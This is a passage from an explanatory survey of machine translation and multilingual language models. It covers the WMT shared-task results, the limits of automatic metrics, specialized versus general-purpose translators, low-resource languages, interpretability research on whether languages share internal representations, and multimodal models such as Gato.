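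A year later the general models' lead was wider. The organizers compared 60 systems, and human judges scored about half of the 30 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won in 14 pairs, according to *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025). Report co-author Konstantin Dranch notes in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark* (2025) that the older commercial services Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below the large language models on every task.

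The judges are professional annotators who work with whole documents. Under the main protocol, Error Span Annotation, they mark each error in a passage as minor or major, then score the passage from 0 to 100. Saying that a court allowed an appeal it actually dismissed is a major error, while clumsy word order that leaves the meaning clear is a minor one. For two language pairs in 2025, annotators used a more detailed scheme that also records the type of each error. The organizers then put systems with no reliable difference between them into one group, so several can share first place, which is how Claude could win nine of 11 pairs and Unbabel eight.

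The annotators also scored translations by professional human translators, without treating them as the standard. The human translations reached the top group in seven of 11 language pairs in 2024, but in only six of 15 in 2025. These results show that a leading model often matches or beats the translation that a conference can commission, but they do not show how it compares with an excellent translator who has enough time. Each human translation came from one agency, and agencies vary. In 2024 an automatic check suggested that the Hindi translation was poor. The agency insisted that it was flawless, but the judges later placed it in the third group.

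The tests had also become too easy for some language pairs. In 2024 the best translations from English into Spanish were close to flawless. So for 2025 the organizers used a program that predicts, from the source text alone, how hard a document will be to translate, and they kept the hardest news articles, social media threads and speech transcripts. Speech was the most difficult material, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors. Literary texts were the easiest, but the organizers had too few of them to select the hard ones. On special test sets, the best systems still handled some things poorly, including unusual spelling, technical terms and grammatical gender.

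### Why the leaders on automatic scores fell

In both 2024 and 2025, one entry dominated the automatic ranking but did much less well with human judges. Unbabel's system ranked first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs in 2024. Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first in all but one pair in 2025, but human judges placed it considerably lower than the top systems. It was still the best of the smaller, openly released models.

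Kocmi and colleagues think the 2024 leader benefited from how it chose its output. It wrote many candidate translations of each text, used COMET to compare every candidate with the others, and submitted the one with the highest average score. COMET is a neural network trained on human ratings to score translations, and the organizers also used it for their automatic ranking.

Suppose a system writes eight translations that all deserve a score of 80, and the metric is wrong by up to five points either way. If the system picks the translation with the highest metric score, it will submit the one the metric overrates most, perhaps at 84. A rival that writes a single translation of the same quality will get 80 on average. The automatic ranking then shows a lead of four points, though human judges see no difference. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned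 in advance that its scores might favor systems that choose among candidates in this way.

A more basic problem with older metrics is that they struggle to rank today's translations. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested how well automatic methods rank eight machine translations of the same text. They used human-scored translations from the 2025 test, covering about 200 English texts translated into Chinese and about 200 into Russian. Their measure is the percentage of pairs that a method orders as the humans did, minus the percentage that it orders the other way, so guessing scores about zero. The best older metric scored 5.2 for Chinese and 8.6 for Russian. The best language models, asked which of two translations was better, scored 23.1 and 30.8. This is a large improvement, but the models still often disagree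 with the human judges.

Ranking whole systems is easier than ranking translations of a single text, because scoring errors average out over hundreds of passages. WMT's 2026 comparison of evaluation methods included a measure of how well each method ranks systems, where 1 is perfect. A variant of BLEU scored 0.885 and the best language model scored 0.924, according to figures reproduced in *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report on Tencent's newest translation models. BLEU is therefore still useful for separating good systems from bad ones, but it is unreliable for ranking the best systems, which are close in quality and in some cases have been tuned to a metric.

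### The 2026 round

The organizers changed the human evaluation for 2026, and the report's subtitle became "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". "Contrastive" means an annotator judges several translations of the same text at once, the method that gives *Contrastive ESA* (2026) its title. "Dynamic" means annotators judge weaker systems less and less often as the evaluation proceeds, which leaves more time for close contests. The WMT (2026) rules called for human judgment of every entry except obviously broken ones, and ruled out an automatic ranking beforehand.

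Two other changes affect how to interpret the results. First, each text came with instructions, such as to write formally, use a given glossary or keep a web page's formatting intact, and ignoring them counted as an error. This favors models that can follow written instructions. The only instruction Google's 2016 translator accepted was a token for the target language. Second, many language pairs had no human translation for comparison. According to WMT, the reference translations that did exist were machine output that people had corrected or that software had selected and reviewed. The 2026 data therefore add nothing to the count of how often machines beat an independent human translator.

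The entries show how far the methods had moved from training a translation network. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the conference program, which includes several systems in which language models act as a team of agents that draft, check and repair translations. The program also includes a system for Northern Sámi and English that relies on dictionaries and rules, much as systems did before statistical translation.

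The entry by Wu, Troshin and colleagues covered all 23 translation directions without any model trained specifically to translate. It worked in these steps:

1. A general-purpose model translates the text, then receives its own translation with a request to make it better. It repeats this until there are eight versions.
2. Another call to a general-purpose model compares the versions two at a time. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed, because models tend to favor a position. An older judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave inconsistent verdicts on about half of the Chinese pairs when the order changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so on about 13%.
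3. The version with the best record of wins and losses goes forward.

The team ran this with both Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4, then used further comparisons to choose between the two winners. That took 142 judgments for each text. Gemini 3.5 Flash made all the judgments, including those of its own translations, so it may have favored them. The design also shows that the same general-purpose model can now write a translation, revise it and evaluate it.

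Developers have published their own scores on the 2026 test texts. AI judges gave those scores, which are separate from the conference's human ranking, so they can suggest which systems are strong but not which one won.

### The case for specializing

The best argument for a dedicated translation model, meaning one trained or adapted mainly to translate, is cost. General-purpose models are large and often slow, and someone who only needs translation pays for abilities they don't use.

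Cohere, a Canadian AI company, built its translation model North Small Translate and its general model Command A+ on the same foundation, which has 218 billion parameters, 25 billion of them active for any one token. This makes comparing the two unusually direct. Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026), in *North Small Translate*, had GPT-5.6 Sol score both models' translations of the 2026 WMT texts. The translation model scored 83.6 without reasoning before translating, while the general model scored 76.5 even with reasoning.

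Much of the gain came from careful choice of training examples. After an initial round of training, the model already translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error, so training on random documents would have improved it little. The team kept the documents the model got wrong. For each one, a second model marked the errors in the draft translation and a third corrected them, in up to ten rounds. The team then trained the first model to make the corrected version more likely and the flawed draft less likely. This step alone raised the model's average on the 2025 test from 76.2 to 80.1.

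The next step rewarded the model for translations that an AI judge rated highly, but it made translation worse in a few low-resource languages. The researchers attribute the decline to the judge, which was weak in those languages. They reversed it with a short final round of training, which brought the average to 81.8.

Cohere's comparison warrants caution because it left out models with more than a trillion parameters and because its lead author, as the paper discloses, helps organize WMT's translation task. The result also depends on the test. On an older set of texts, scored by a neural metric, Command A+ was slightly ahead of its specialized counterpart, 81.0 to 80.6. Google Translate scored 80.8 on that set, but 68.2 on the 2026 texts, where it was third from last. The researchers regard the older set as nearly solved, so that the metric mostly reflects preferences for certain words.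 That is plausible because such metrics distinguish poorly between good translations, but buyers should still test the systems on their own documents.

Smaller specialized models show a similar advantage. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Meta's translation models for 1,600 languages, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, all matched or beat a general model with 70 billion. Google reports that the 12-billion-parameter TranslateGemma, a Gemma 3 model with further training on translation, beat the general Gemma 3 with 27 billion. Both general models were far smaller than the largest available, so neither result shows that a small translator can beat the leading general-purpose models.

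Zheng and colleagues at Tencent did test against leading models, in November 2026. Their largest model, Hy-MT3-30B-A3B, has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. They estimate the computation for a translation as

2 × active parameters × tokens generated

For a translation of 150 tokens, this comes to 0.9 trillion operations. A general model with 30 billion active parameters that first writes 1,350 tokens of reasoning needs 90 trillion, a hundred times as many. The table gives average scores over four sets of tests, which include the 2026 WMT texts. The first score is the mean from two AI judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and an older Qwen model. The second comes from another judge, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, with a different scoring method.

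| Model | Reasons first? | Two judges | Third judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-MT3-30B-A3B | No | 88.50 | 81.87 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | No | 88.02 | 81.08 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | No | 86.01 | 81.47 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | No | 84.27 | 78.98 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Yes | 94.09 | 82.68 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Yes | 92.13 | 82.77 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 92.08 | 82.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | 91.84 | 83.25 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Yes | 91.45 | 82.56 |
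| Gemini 4 Argon | Yes | 89.92 | 82.23 |

Hy-MT3 scores highest among the models that answer directly, but its lead over Qwen3.8-Max is small, and the team tested GPT, Claude and Gemini only with reasoning. Six general models that reason first score higher than Hy-MT3 regardless of which judges do the scoring, while another, GLM-5.3, scores lower. Reasoning therefore seems to improve translation, but it requires much more computation.

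The order among the leaders is far less certain. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads by almost two points on the first score, but it is also one of the two judges that produced that score. It falls to fourth under the third judge. Qwen and OpenAI also have models among both the tested models and the judges. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first under the third judge and is unrelated to any of the judges, but it leads GPT-6.1 Sol by only 0.29 points.

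Tencent's team also compared its AI judges with ten professional annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. When different annotators scored the same translation, their scores had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 for repeated runs of the AI judges. Experts set the right answers by revising the annotators' own scores. By that standard, the AI judges picked the better of two translations 59.9% of the time, and the annotators averaged 54.7%, although three of the ten did better than the AI. Consistent scores can still be wrong, and 59.9% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so differences of a point or two between good systems mean little.

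Specialization helped least where translation depends on knowledge of the subject. On long Chinese and English texts from technical fields, the specialized Hy-MT3 scored 88.93, while Qwen3.8-Max scored 92.30 and Kimi-K3.1-Pro 92.04, all without reasoning. Zheng and colleagues suggest that larger models can store more facts. Translating a medical paper, for example, requires knowing which of several terms a cardiologist would use, and a broadly trained model is more likely to have been trained on text that uses the right one.

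Dedicated and general models are also less opposed than they seem, because most of the new translators begin as general language models. Omnilingual MT starts from Meta's Llama 3, TranslateGemma starts from Gemma 3, and North Small Translate shares its foundation with Command A+. Tencent does not name the model that Hy-MT3 started from, but Hy-MT3 also takes instructions in ordinary language. A developer who wanted a translator in 2016 trained a network on translations from random starting values, whereas the usual method in 2026 is to take a model that has already learned from general text and specialize it for translation. Cohere kept some general instruction data in its translator's training so that the model would follow requests about tone or terminology.

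### Languages that models can read but not write

People speak about 7,000 languages, which makes some 49 million translation directions. Developers who say a model translates between any pair mean any pair of the languages it officially covers. North Small Translate covers 50 languages and Hy-MT3 covers 102, while No Language Left Behind covered just over 200 in 2022. A model's performance can drop sharply outside its official languages. Hy-MT2, Tencent's predecessor to Hy-MT3, officially covered 38. When the team tested it between Chinese and 64 languages outside that set, the largest version scored 63.9 and the smallest 24.4. Their Hy-MT3 successors, whose training included those languages, scored 91.5 and 73.5.

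Omnilingual MT has the longest list of any system that researchers have tested, but its length depends on what counts as translation.

| What the system can do | Languages | Share of about 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Translate from the language, with non-trivial results | 1,600 | 23% |
| Translate into the language, with non-trivial results | About 1,200 | 17% |
| Understand the language "sufficiently well" | Over 400 | 6% |

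According to Alastruey and colleagues, earlier models understood about 200 languages sufficiently well, so the figure in the last row is double the earlier one. "Non-trivial" is a low bar, and translations in most of the 1,600 languages are unlikely to be reliable. The figures for writing apply to only one of the project's two designs. The other, which has a separate encoder and decoder like the older translators, can translate from 1,600 languages but into only 250.

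The gap between reading a language and writing it is wider in ordinary general-purpose models. The team had models translate Bible text from English into 1,560 languages. Many models could interpret a little-supported language, but when they tried to write it, their output didn't even remotely resemble it.

People have the same difficulty. A Spanish speaker can work out much of a Portuguese newspaper from shared words and context, but could not write an article for it. A reader can skip an unfamiliar word or guess at an ending, but a writer has to choose every word, ending and spelling. A model that translates into English also writes in its strongest language, as GPT-3 did.

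To narrow the gap, Meta's team continued Llama 3's training on text in many more languages and enlarged its vocabulary to 256,000 tokens, which better handles scripts that the original split badly. The team added artificial sentence pairs from back-translation and real ones mined from the web. People also wrote a small set of new translations for 108 languages that had extremely little data. When translating, the system can look up relevant examples to guide it, which allows some improvement without retraining.

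Testing is also difficult because existing collections of text in small languages are disproportionately religious and formal. A model that translates Bible verses acceptably may still fail on a text message or a vaccination leaflet. The team therefore built a new test set with a wider range of material, but it covers only 275 of the 1,600 languages, about a sixth.

Quality is uneven even among languages with plenty of data. Cohere had people mark errors in the output of one strong system, better than Command A+ but worse than North Small Translate. The table gives the percentage of segments, roughly paragraphs, with at least one major error.

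| Translation from English into | 2024 WMT texts | 2026 WMT texts |
|---|---|---|
| German | 22.9% | 37.1% |
| Arabic | 19.7% | 34.9% |
| Spanish (Mexico) | 14.2% | 34.9% |
| Japanese | 14.6% | 28.9% |
| Korean | 29.9% | 19.3% |
| Chinese (simplified) | 14.4% | 18.1% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 6.6% | 17.5% |
| French | 7.6% | 13.9% |
| Italian | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| Average | 15.8% | 24.0% |

The 2026 texts are harder, so the rise does not show that the system got worse. Different people judged different languages, and some may be stricter than others, so it is risky to conclude that German is harder than Korean. Still, averaged across nine major languages, a strong system made a serious mistake in about one in four paragraphs of difficult text.

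Translation quality is hard to measure for small languages. Tencent tested translation between Mandarin and five languages of China: Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian in its traditional script, Kazakh in Arabic script, and Cantonese. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.1 with the first two AI judges and 71.8 with the third. For translation among 31 better-supported languages, excluding Chinese and English, it scored 92.7 and 89.7 respectively. Either the first two judges missed serious errors or the third flagged errors that were not there. Developers increasingly use such judges to train models as well as to test them. Tencent also left Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, which were among the smallest target languages in the competition, out of its run on the 2026 WMT texts.

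## 2016 to 2026: do the languages share one internal representation?

One network can contain many separate translators, or it can turn sentences with the same meaning into similar internal vectors, whatever their language, and do most of its processing on those vectors. A network with shared vectors could learn from English text that Ottawa is the capital of Canada and then give the answer in Korean, while separate translators would have to learn the fact again from Korean text.

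Zero-shot translation hinted at sharing, but a translation score measures only the output. Since 2016, researchers have therefore tried to examine the vectors themselves.

### Pictures of the 2016 translator

Google's researchers looked for an interlingua in their 2016 translator by plotting the vectors that attention passes to the decoder, one for each step of a translation. They took 74 sentences that existed in English, Japanese and Korean, and had the model translate each version into the other two languages. The 444 translations produced 9,978 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

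The researchers displayed them with t-SNE, which places points in three dimensions so that close neighbours in the original space tend to stay close. Coloured by meaning, the points formed distinct clusters, generally with one meaning in each. One cluster held the translations of a sentence about the altitude of the stratosphere, with all three source languages mixed together. Schuster and colleagues interpreted this as a "sign of existence of an interlingua".

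The same paper had a counterexample, a model trained only on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish. The vectors for many of its zero-shot translations from Portuguese to Spanish lay in a large separate region, and these translations tended to have lower BLEU scores. The farther a zero-shot translation's vectors were from those of a trained direction, the lower its score tended to be. The correlation was −0.42, so distance accounted for about 18% of the variation in scores. This model seems to have had a shared representation for some sentences but not for others.

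A projection is weak evidence in any case. t-SNE preserves neighbours but distorts larger distances, so the gaps between clusters mean little. The picture also cannot show why two sentences are close. The stratosphere sentence contains the figures 10 and 50, which may look the same in all three languages and could place its translations close together even if the model did not represent their meaning. Stap notes that early studies of this kind did not measure the sharing for each language, and did little to examine whether it helps a model apply what it learns in one language to another.

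### Comparing 103 languages

Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, replaced the picture with a number. They studied a Google translation model for 103 languages, using nearly 3,000 test sentences that existed in every one of them. For any two languages, their method works as follows:

1. At a given layer, average the vectors of each sentence's tokens, so that every sentence has one vector per language.
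2. Reduce each language's vectors to the directions in which they vary most.
3. Find the combinations of directions in one language that correlate best with combinations in the other, and average the correlations.

A score near 1 means that a simple linear formula converts one language's vectors into the other's. The sentences' vectors then form the same arrangement in both languages, though not necessarily in the same place.

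Languages grouped by family, and within families by branch. The Slavic languages formed roughly the tree that linguists draw for them. Serbian and Croatian are nearly the same language, but they were written in different alphabets and had no word pieces in common. Each was still the other's closest neighbour in the vectors for word pieces, and by the top of the encoder they practically coincided. The model could not have matched them by spelling, so it must have grouped them by how their words are used.

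The overlap was only partial, however. When the model translated into English, the source languages became more alike from layer to layer, but their similarity scores only reached around 0.5 to 0.6, according to *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022). When it translated from English, the vectors for English sentences grew less alike through the encoder's layers, depending on the target language. An interlingua would represent "The door is red" the same way whether the translation was into French or Thai, but this encoder's representation already varied with the target language.

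### Decoding the middle layers

General-purpose language models mostly have no separate encoder whose output researchers could compare, but their middle layers can be decoded into words. A Transformer keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector h with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the results into probabilities:

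P(next token) = softmax(U h)

where U is the table of stored vectors. Because h has the same length at every layer, researchers can apply the same formula early, for example to the vector from layer 50 of 80. This technique, called the logit lens, gives roughly the word that the model would produce if it stopped there.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama-2, a family of Meta models whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur". The model correctly produced the Chinese word for "flower", but in its middle layers the logit lens gave the English word. The largest model, with 80 layers, typically went through three phases.

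| Layers | Result of the logit lens | Suggested interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | Almost all tokens about equally likely | The model assembles word pieces into words and larger units |
| 41 to 70 | The English word most likely | The vector represents a concept |
| 71 to 80 | The Chinese word most likely | The model turns the concept into a word |

Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 works with concepts, rather than translating French into English and then English into Chinese. A concept's vector would lie closer to the English word than to the Chinese one because the training text was so heavily English, so "flower" would merely be the nearest word to the concept. Their evidence is that most of the middle-layer vector points in directions that have little to do with any word. They measured how closely it matched the vocabulary, on a scale where a typical token's own vector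 scores 100%. The match was only about 20% in the middle layers and rose to 30% at the end. However, they tested only very simple tasks with one-word answers, and the logit lens cannot decode the part of the vector unrelated to words, where most of the concept would be.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, made a broader claim. They propose that a model places inputs with the same meaning near one another, whatever their language or format, and they named this shared space after a theory about the human brain. If h(x) is the model's vector for an input x, the hypothesis predicts that

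similarity(h(sentence), h(its translation)) > similarity(h(sentence), h(an unrelated sentence))

With 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs, this held for all four models they tested, most clearly in the middle layers.

Comparing models trained on different mixes of languages helps to separate shared representation from a preference for English. When the mostly English Llama models processed Chinese text, their middle layers decoded into English. When Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese, processed English text, its middle layers decoded into Chinese. BLOOM, whose training data was more balanced, had no clear dominant language in its middle layers, yet its representations of translations were still close together. Sharing therefore does not depend on English. The shared space seems to lie nearest to whichever language supplied most of the training text.

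Wu and colleagues found similar patterns outside ordinary text. The vector for "5+3" was close to the one for "five plus three" and somewhat less close to the one for "two plus six", which has the same value. When Llama-3 processed program code, its middle layers often decoded into English words for what came next. Models that take images or sound showed the same effect. Developers commonly build such models on top of a trained language model, which partly explains why their vectors are close to those of English words. The researchers also used English words to alter the middle-layer vectors, and the output for other kinds of input changed as predicted, which is evidence that the models use the shared space.

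### An antonym in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced individual steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. A single artificial neuron is hard to interpret because it usually responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million units called features. Each feature is rarely active, and many correspond to a recognizable concept. For a given prompt, they then calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the output.

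They gave the model a request for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In French, the computation went roughly like this:

1. Features that respond to French text, such as one for an opening quotation mark in French, become active. Others combine the pieces of "contraire" (opposite) into one word.
2. Features for small size become active at "petit", and features for antonyms become active at the end of the prompt. Both kinds also respond to other languages.
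3. The antonym features change where attention is directed, which leads from "small" to features for "large".
4. The features for "large" and those for French together make "grand" the most likely next word.

The researchers then replaced each ingredient separately.

| Features removed | Features inserted | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Synonym | A word that means "small", in the language of the prompt |
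| Small size | Heat | The opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| Language of the prompt | Another language | The opposite of "small", in the other language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts, yet they produced correct French and Chinese answers. This is much better evidence than a picture of clusters, because the researchers changed the features and the answers changed accordingly. But the synonym swap began to work only at about four times the features' normal strength, so the network was operating outside its usual range. The sharing was also incomplete. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, and only ten were influential enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

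To look beyond single examples, Lindsey and colleagues counted the features active on paragraphs and on their translations. They divided the number active in both languages by the number active in either. If 100 features are active on an English paragraph, 100 on its French translation and 40 on both, the overlap is 40/160, or 25%. Overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. The difference between the models was largest for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. Two models are too few to establish a trend with size, and the tracing method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

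Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested where the sharing comes from by training small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, except in one model trained without it. In every 12-layer model, including the one without English, features in the middle layers responded to several languages, while those in the early and late layers were more specific to one. Four-layer models did not show this pattern, so it may require a certain depth.

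The evidence on grammar is mixed. *The Same but Different*, a study of English and Chinese, found evidence that models use the same circuit where the two languages share a grammatical process. But Harrasse and colleagues found that the circuits for determiners, words such as "the" and "a", were largely separate for each language. That makes sense, since French has both "le" and "la" where English has only "the".

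### Neutral or tilted towards English

Researchers still disagree about the role of English. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) describes one camp that thinks models convert their input into English to reason, and another that thinks they reason with concepts that happen to lie close to English.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that the models' representation space is centred on English. They applied the logit lens to whole sentences that four models wrote in other languages. When Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English in the middle layers, but grammatical words such as "du" did not. For Mandarin, the share of words whose English equivalent appeared was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41%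 in Aya-23-35B. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, the most of the four.

Schut and colleagues also steered the models by subtracting the vector for one idea from the vector for another, such as "hate" from "love", and adding the difference to the model's vectors as it generated text, which pushes the text towards love. Steering vectors made from English text worked best. Even when the output was in another language, they worked better than vectors made from that language. The researchers reason that if the space were neutral between languages, all languages should have worked about equally well. Another possible explanation is that a model trained mostly on English represents a concept more precisely when the text is in English, so English gives a cleaner vector for a concept that all languages share.

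The logit lens may exaggerate the role of English. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same internal vectors. The plain logit lens found the most English. A tuned lens, which corrects each layer's vector before decoding it, mostly found the language of the task. But its correction is trained to predict the final output, so it could hide an English stage. The third method learns which region of the vector space each language's text usually occupies, then checks which region a new vector falls into, without decoding it into words. It found that languages mixed at earlier layers, with less English. The methods often disagreed throughout the training of the two models the researchers followed, and there is no known right answer to check them against. All three did show differences between models, so the role of English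 is not purely an artifact. With the logit lens, for instance, English was much more prominent in Llama-2 than in the more multilingual Apertus.

Lindsey and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these findings. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found shared features for concepts such as "large", but those features had stronger direct connections to English words than to words in other languages. Other languages depended more on additional features that select, for example, the French word. English is therefore the default for output, even though the concept itself isn't tied to any language. Because the logit lens uses the model's output table, we would expect it to show English in such a model.

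*Language Defaults Before Content* (November 2026) supports the idea of a default. It combines the logit lens with patching, in which researchers copy an internal vector from one run of a model into another and see what changes. When the model translated English into Norwegian Nynorsk, the probability of English function words such as "the" rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. For Russian, Cyrillic letters stayed at or below 10% until layer 23, then reached 38% at the next layer. Patching located the same stages. In these examples, though, English was also the source language, which could account for some of the English in the middle layers.

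The language of a text may not be stored in a single place either. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced an internal pattern for "Spanish" with one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In the antonym experiment, by contrast, replacing early language features had changed the language of the output. A model can evidently use one representation of a language to answer questions about it and others to write in it.

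### Facts that do not carry over

If languages share concepts inside a model, they should share facts too, and to some extent they do. Schut and colleagues found that models store the capitals of countries in similar layers regardless of the language of the question. When they blended the English and Dutch vectors for "the capital of Canada is", the model generally still gave the right city, and only the language of the answer changed. But capitals are among the most frequently repeated facts in any language, so these results may not hold for rarer facts.

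A model may answer a question in Persian correctly without having transferred anything from English. It may have learned the fact from Persian text, or guessed from a clue, such as a French-sounding name in a question about someone's nationality. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers continued training an English model on Persian text that they had altered to rule out both possibilities. The model carried over only a small fraction of the facts it had learned in English. Most were general facts, while facts related to Persian culture or places transferred much less often. The researchers deliberately chose a hard case, since English and Persian use different scripts and share little vocabulary.

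How well a model can use a fact in another language seems to depend heavily on script. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) compared questions in the language where a fact originated with the same questions in other languages, adjusting for question difficulty and how well the model read each language. Accuracy was 13% lower when the scripts differed, with no significant gap when they were the same. One cause was that a model that has learned about a person from English text has to recognize the same name in Persian or Korean letters, where several spellings may be possible. Teaching models to reason about those spellings before answering reduced the gap considerably.

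This helps explain how a model can have shared concepts and still fail to use them. A fact may be stored in a form accessible from any language, but the question must first activate the right concept, and the model must then express the answer in the right words. Harrasse and colleagues found problems with both steps in their small models. Arabic words were split into so many fragments that the first layers were taken up with reassembling them, and the late features that produce words in languages other than English were weak.

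Further training helps, but no method is best on every measure. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. It distinguishes accuracy from consistency, which is whether a model gives the same answer in every language. A model could get half the questions right in both English and Thai but be right about different halves. Training on correct answers raised accuracy the most. A method aimed directly at consistency improved consistency the most, but the gain did not carry over to questions that the model had to answer in its own words. The gains from reinforcement learning with a reward pooled across languages carried over best, including to languages not used in training, at least for a model that was already multilingual.

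### Do separate models converge?

So far, the question has been whether languages share a representation inside one model. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that separately trained models also develop more similar representations as they improve, even if one learns from text and another from pictures. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it, a photograph and its caption are both projections of the same underlying world, and a model that learns enough from either kind of data approaches a representation of that world.

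One way to test this is to compare neighbours. For each of 1,000 captioned photographs, software finds the ten other photographs with the closest vectors in a vision model and the ten other captions with the closest vectors in a language model. It then counts the items that appear in both lists. By chance, the lists would share about 1% of their items. Huh and colleagues found that similarity between models grew as the models became more capable.

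Part of that growth came from the way researchers measured similarity. Gröger and colleagues showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some similarity scores rise because models are larger or because researchers pick the best match among many layers. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs, so that photographs no longer matched their captions, and checking what score arose by chance. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), scores that compare the whole arrangement of vectors mostly stopped rising with model size after the correction, while agreement about close neighbours continued to rise. Two models might both place a photograph of a dog near one of a wolf, but differ in how far they place either from a photograph of a bridge. SVCCA, the method that Kudugunta and colleagues had used, was one of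 the measures that lost its upward trend. This does not invalidate their grouping of languages by family, but it is a reason to interpret a raw score of 0.5 or 0.6 cautiously.

Shi, Han and colleagues replied in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that the correction can itself remove a trend because of how it handles the choice of the best layer. They consider it open whether models converge in overall arrangement as well as in close neighbours.

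*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) raises a different objection, based on comparing language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models resembled one another most in the layers that process the input, before they settle on an answer, and most on hard problems that they got wrong. Untrained models with random parameters were more alike (similarity 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Training therefore reduced the resemblance, some of which comes from the models' common design. These figures use one of the disputed measures that compare whole arrangements, so they do not rule out growing agreement about close neighbours.

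Even if the convergence is real, its cause is uncertain. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to. Models trained on much the same web pages could converge because they have learned the same habits of writers and photographers. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on a common statistical description of their data, but argues that this does not establish a single reality behind it. It proposes studying how models use their representations in tasks, as the swaps in Claude did for the concept of "small".

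## 2022 to 2026: one model beyond text, and whether skills carry over

The general text models of 2022 could translate, summarize and answer questions. The Transformer inside them processes sequences of vectors, which software can make from text, a photograph, a recording or the joint angles of a robot arm. Developers have since built single models that handle several of these kinds of data, but this does not show that learning one task makes a model better at the others.

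### Turning pictures, sound and movement into tokens

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, introduced Gato, a DeepMind model that could play Atari video games, write captions for photographs, chat, and stack blocks with a robot arm. Software first turns all of its inputs into one long sequence:

- Text becomes word pieces from a list of 32,000.
- A button press becomes a whole number from 0 to 1,023.
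- A measurement, such as a joint angle, goes onto a scale from −1 to 1, which the software divides into 1,024 equal steps. It then adds 32,000 to the number of the step, so a value of 0.5 falls on step 768 and becomes token 32,768.
- A picture becomes squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small network turns each square into a vector. A picture of 128 by 128 pixels makes 64 squares.

Gato did not use sound, but other models treat sound much like pictures. Software cuts a recording into short slices, and a small network turns each slice into a vector. Producing sound is harder, because a model that picks tokens needs a finite list to pick from. A common solution is a codebook, a learned list of typical slices. Each real slice gets the number of the closest entry. With 50 slices a second, ten seconds of speech becomes 500 numbers, which a model can learn to predict the way it predicts words.

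Gato trains much as GPT-2 did, by predicting each token from the ones before it, except that only some predictions count:

loss = −Σ m_l × log p(s_l | s₁, …, s_l₋₁)

Here m_l is 1 if token l is text or an action, and 0 if it is part of a picture or a sensor reading. The model therefore learns to predict text and actions, but not pictures or sensor readings.

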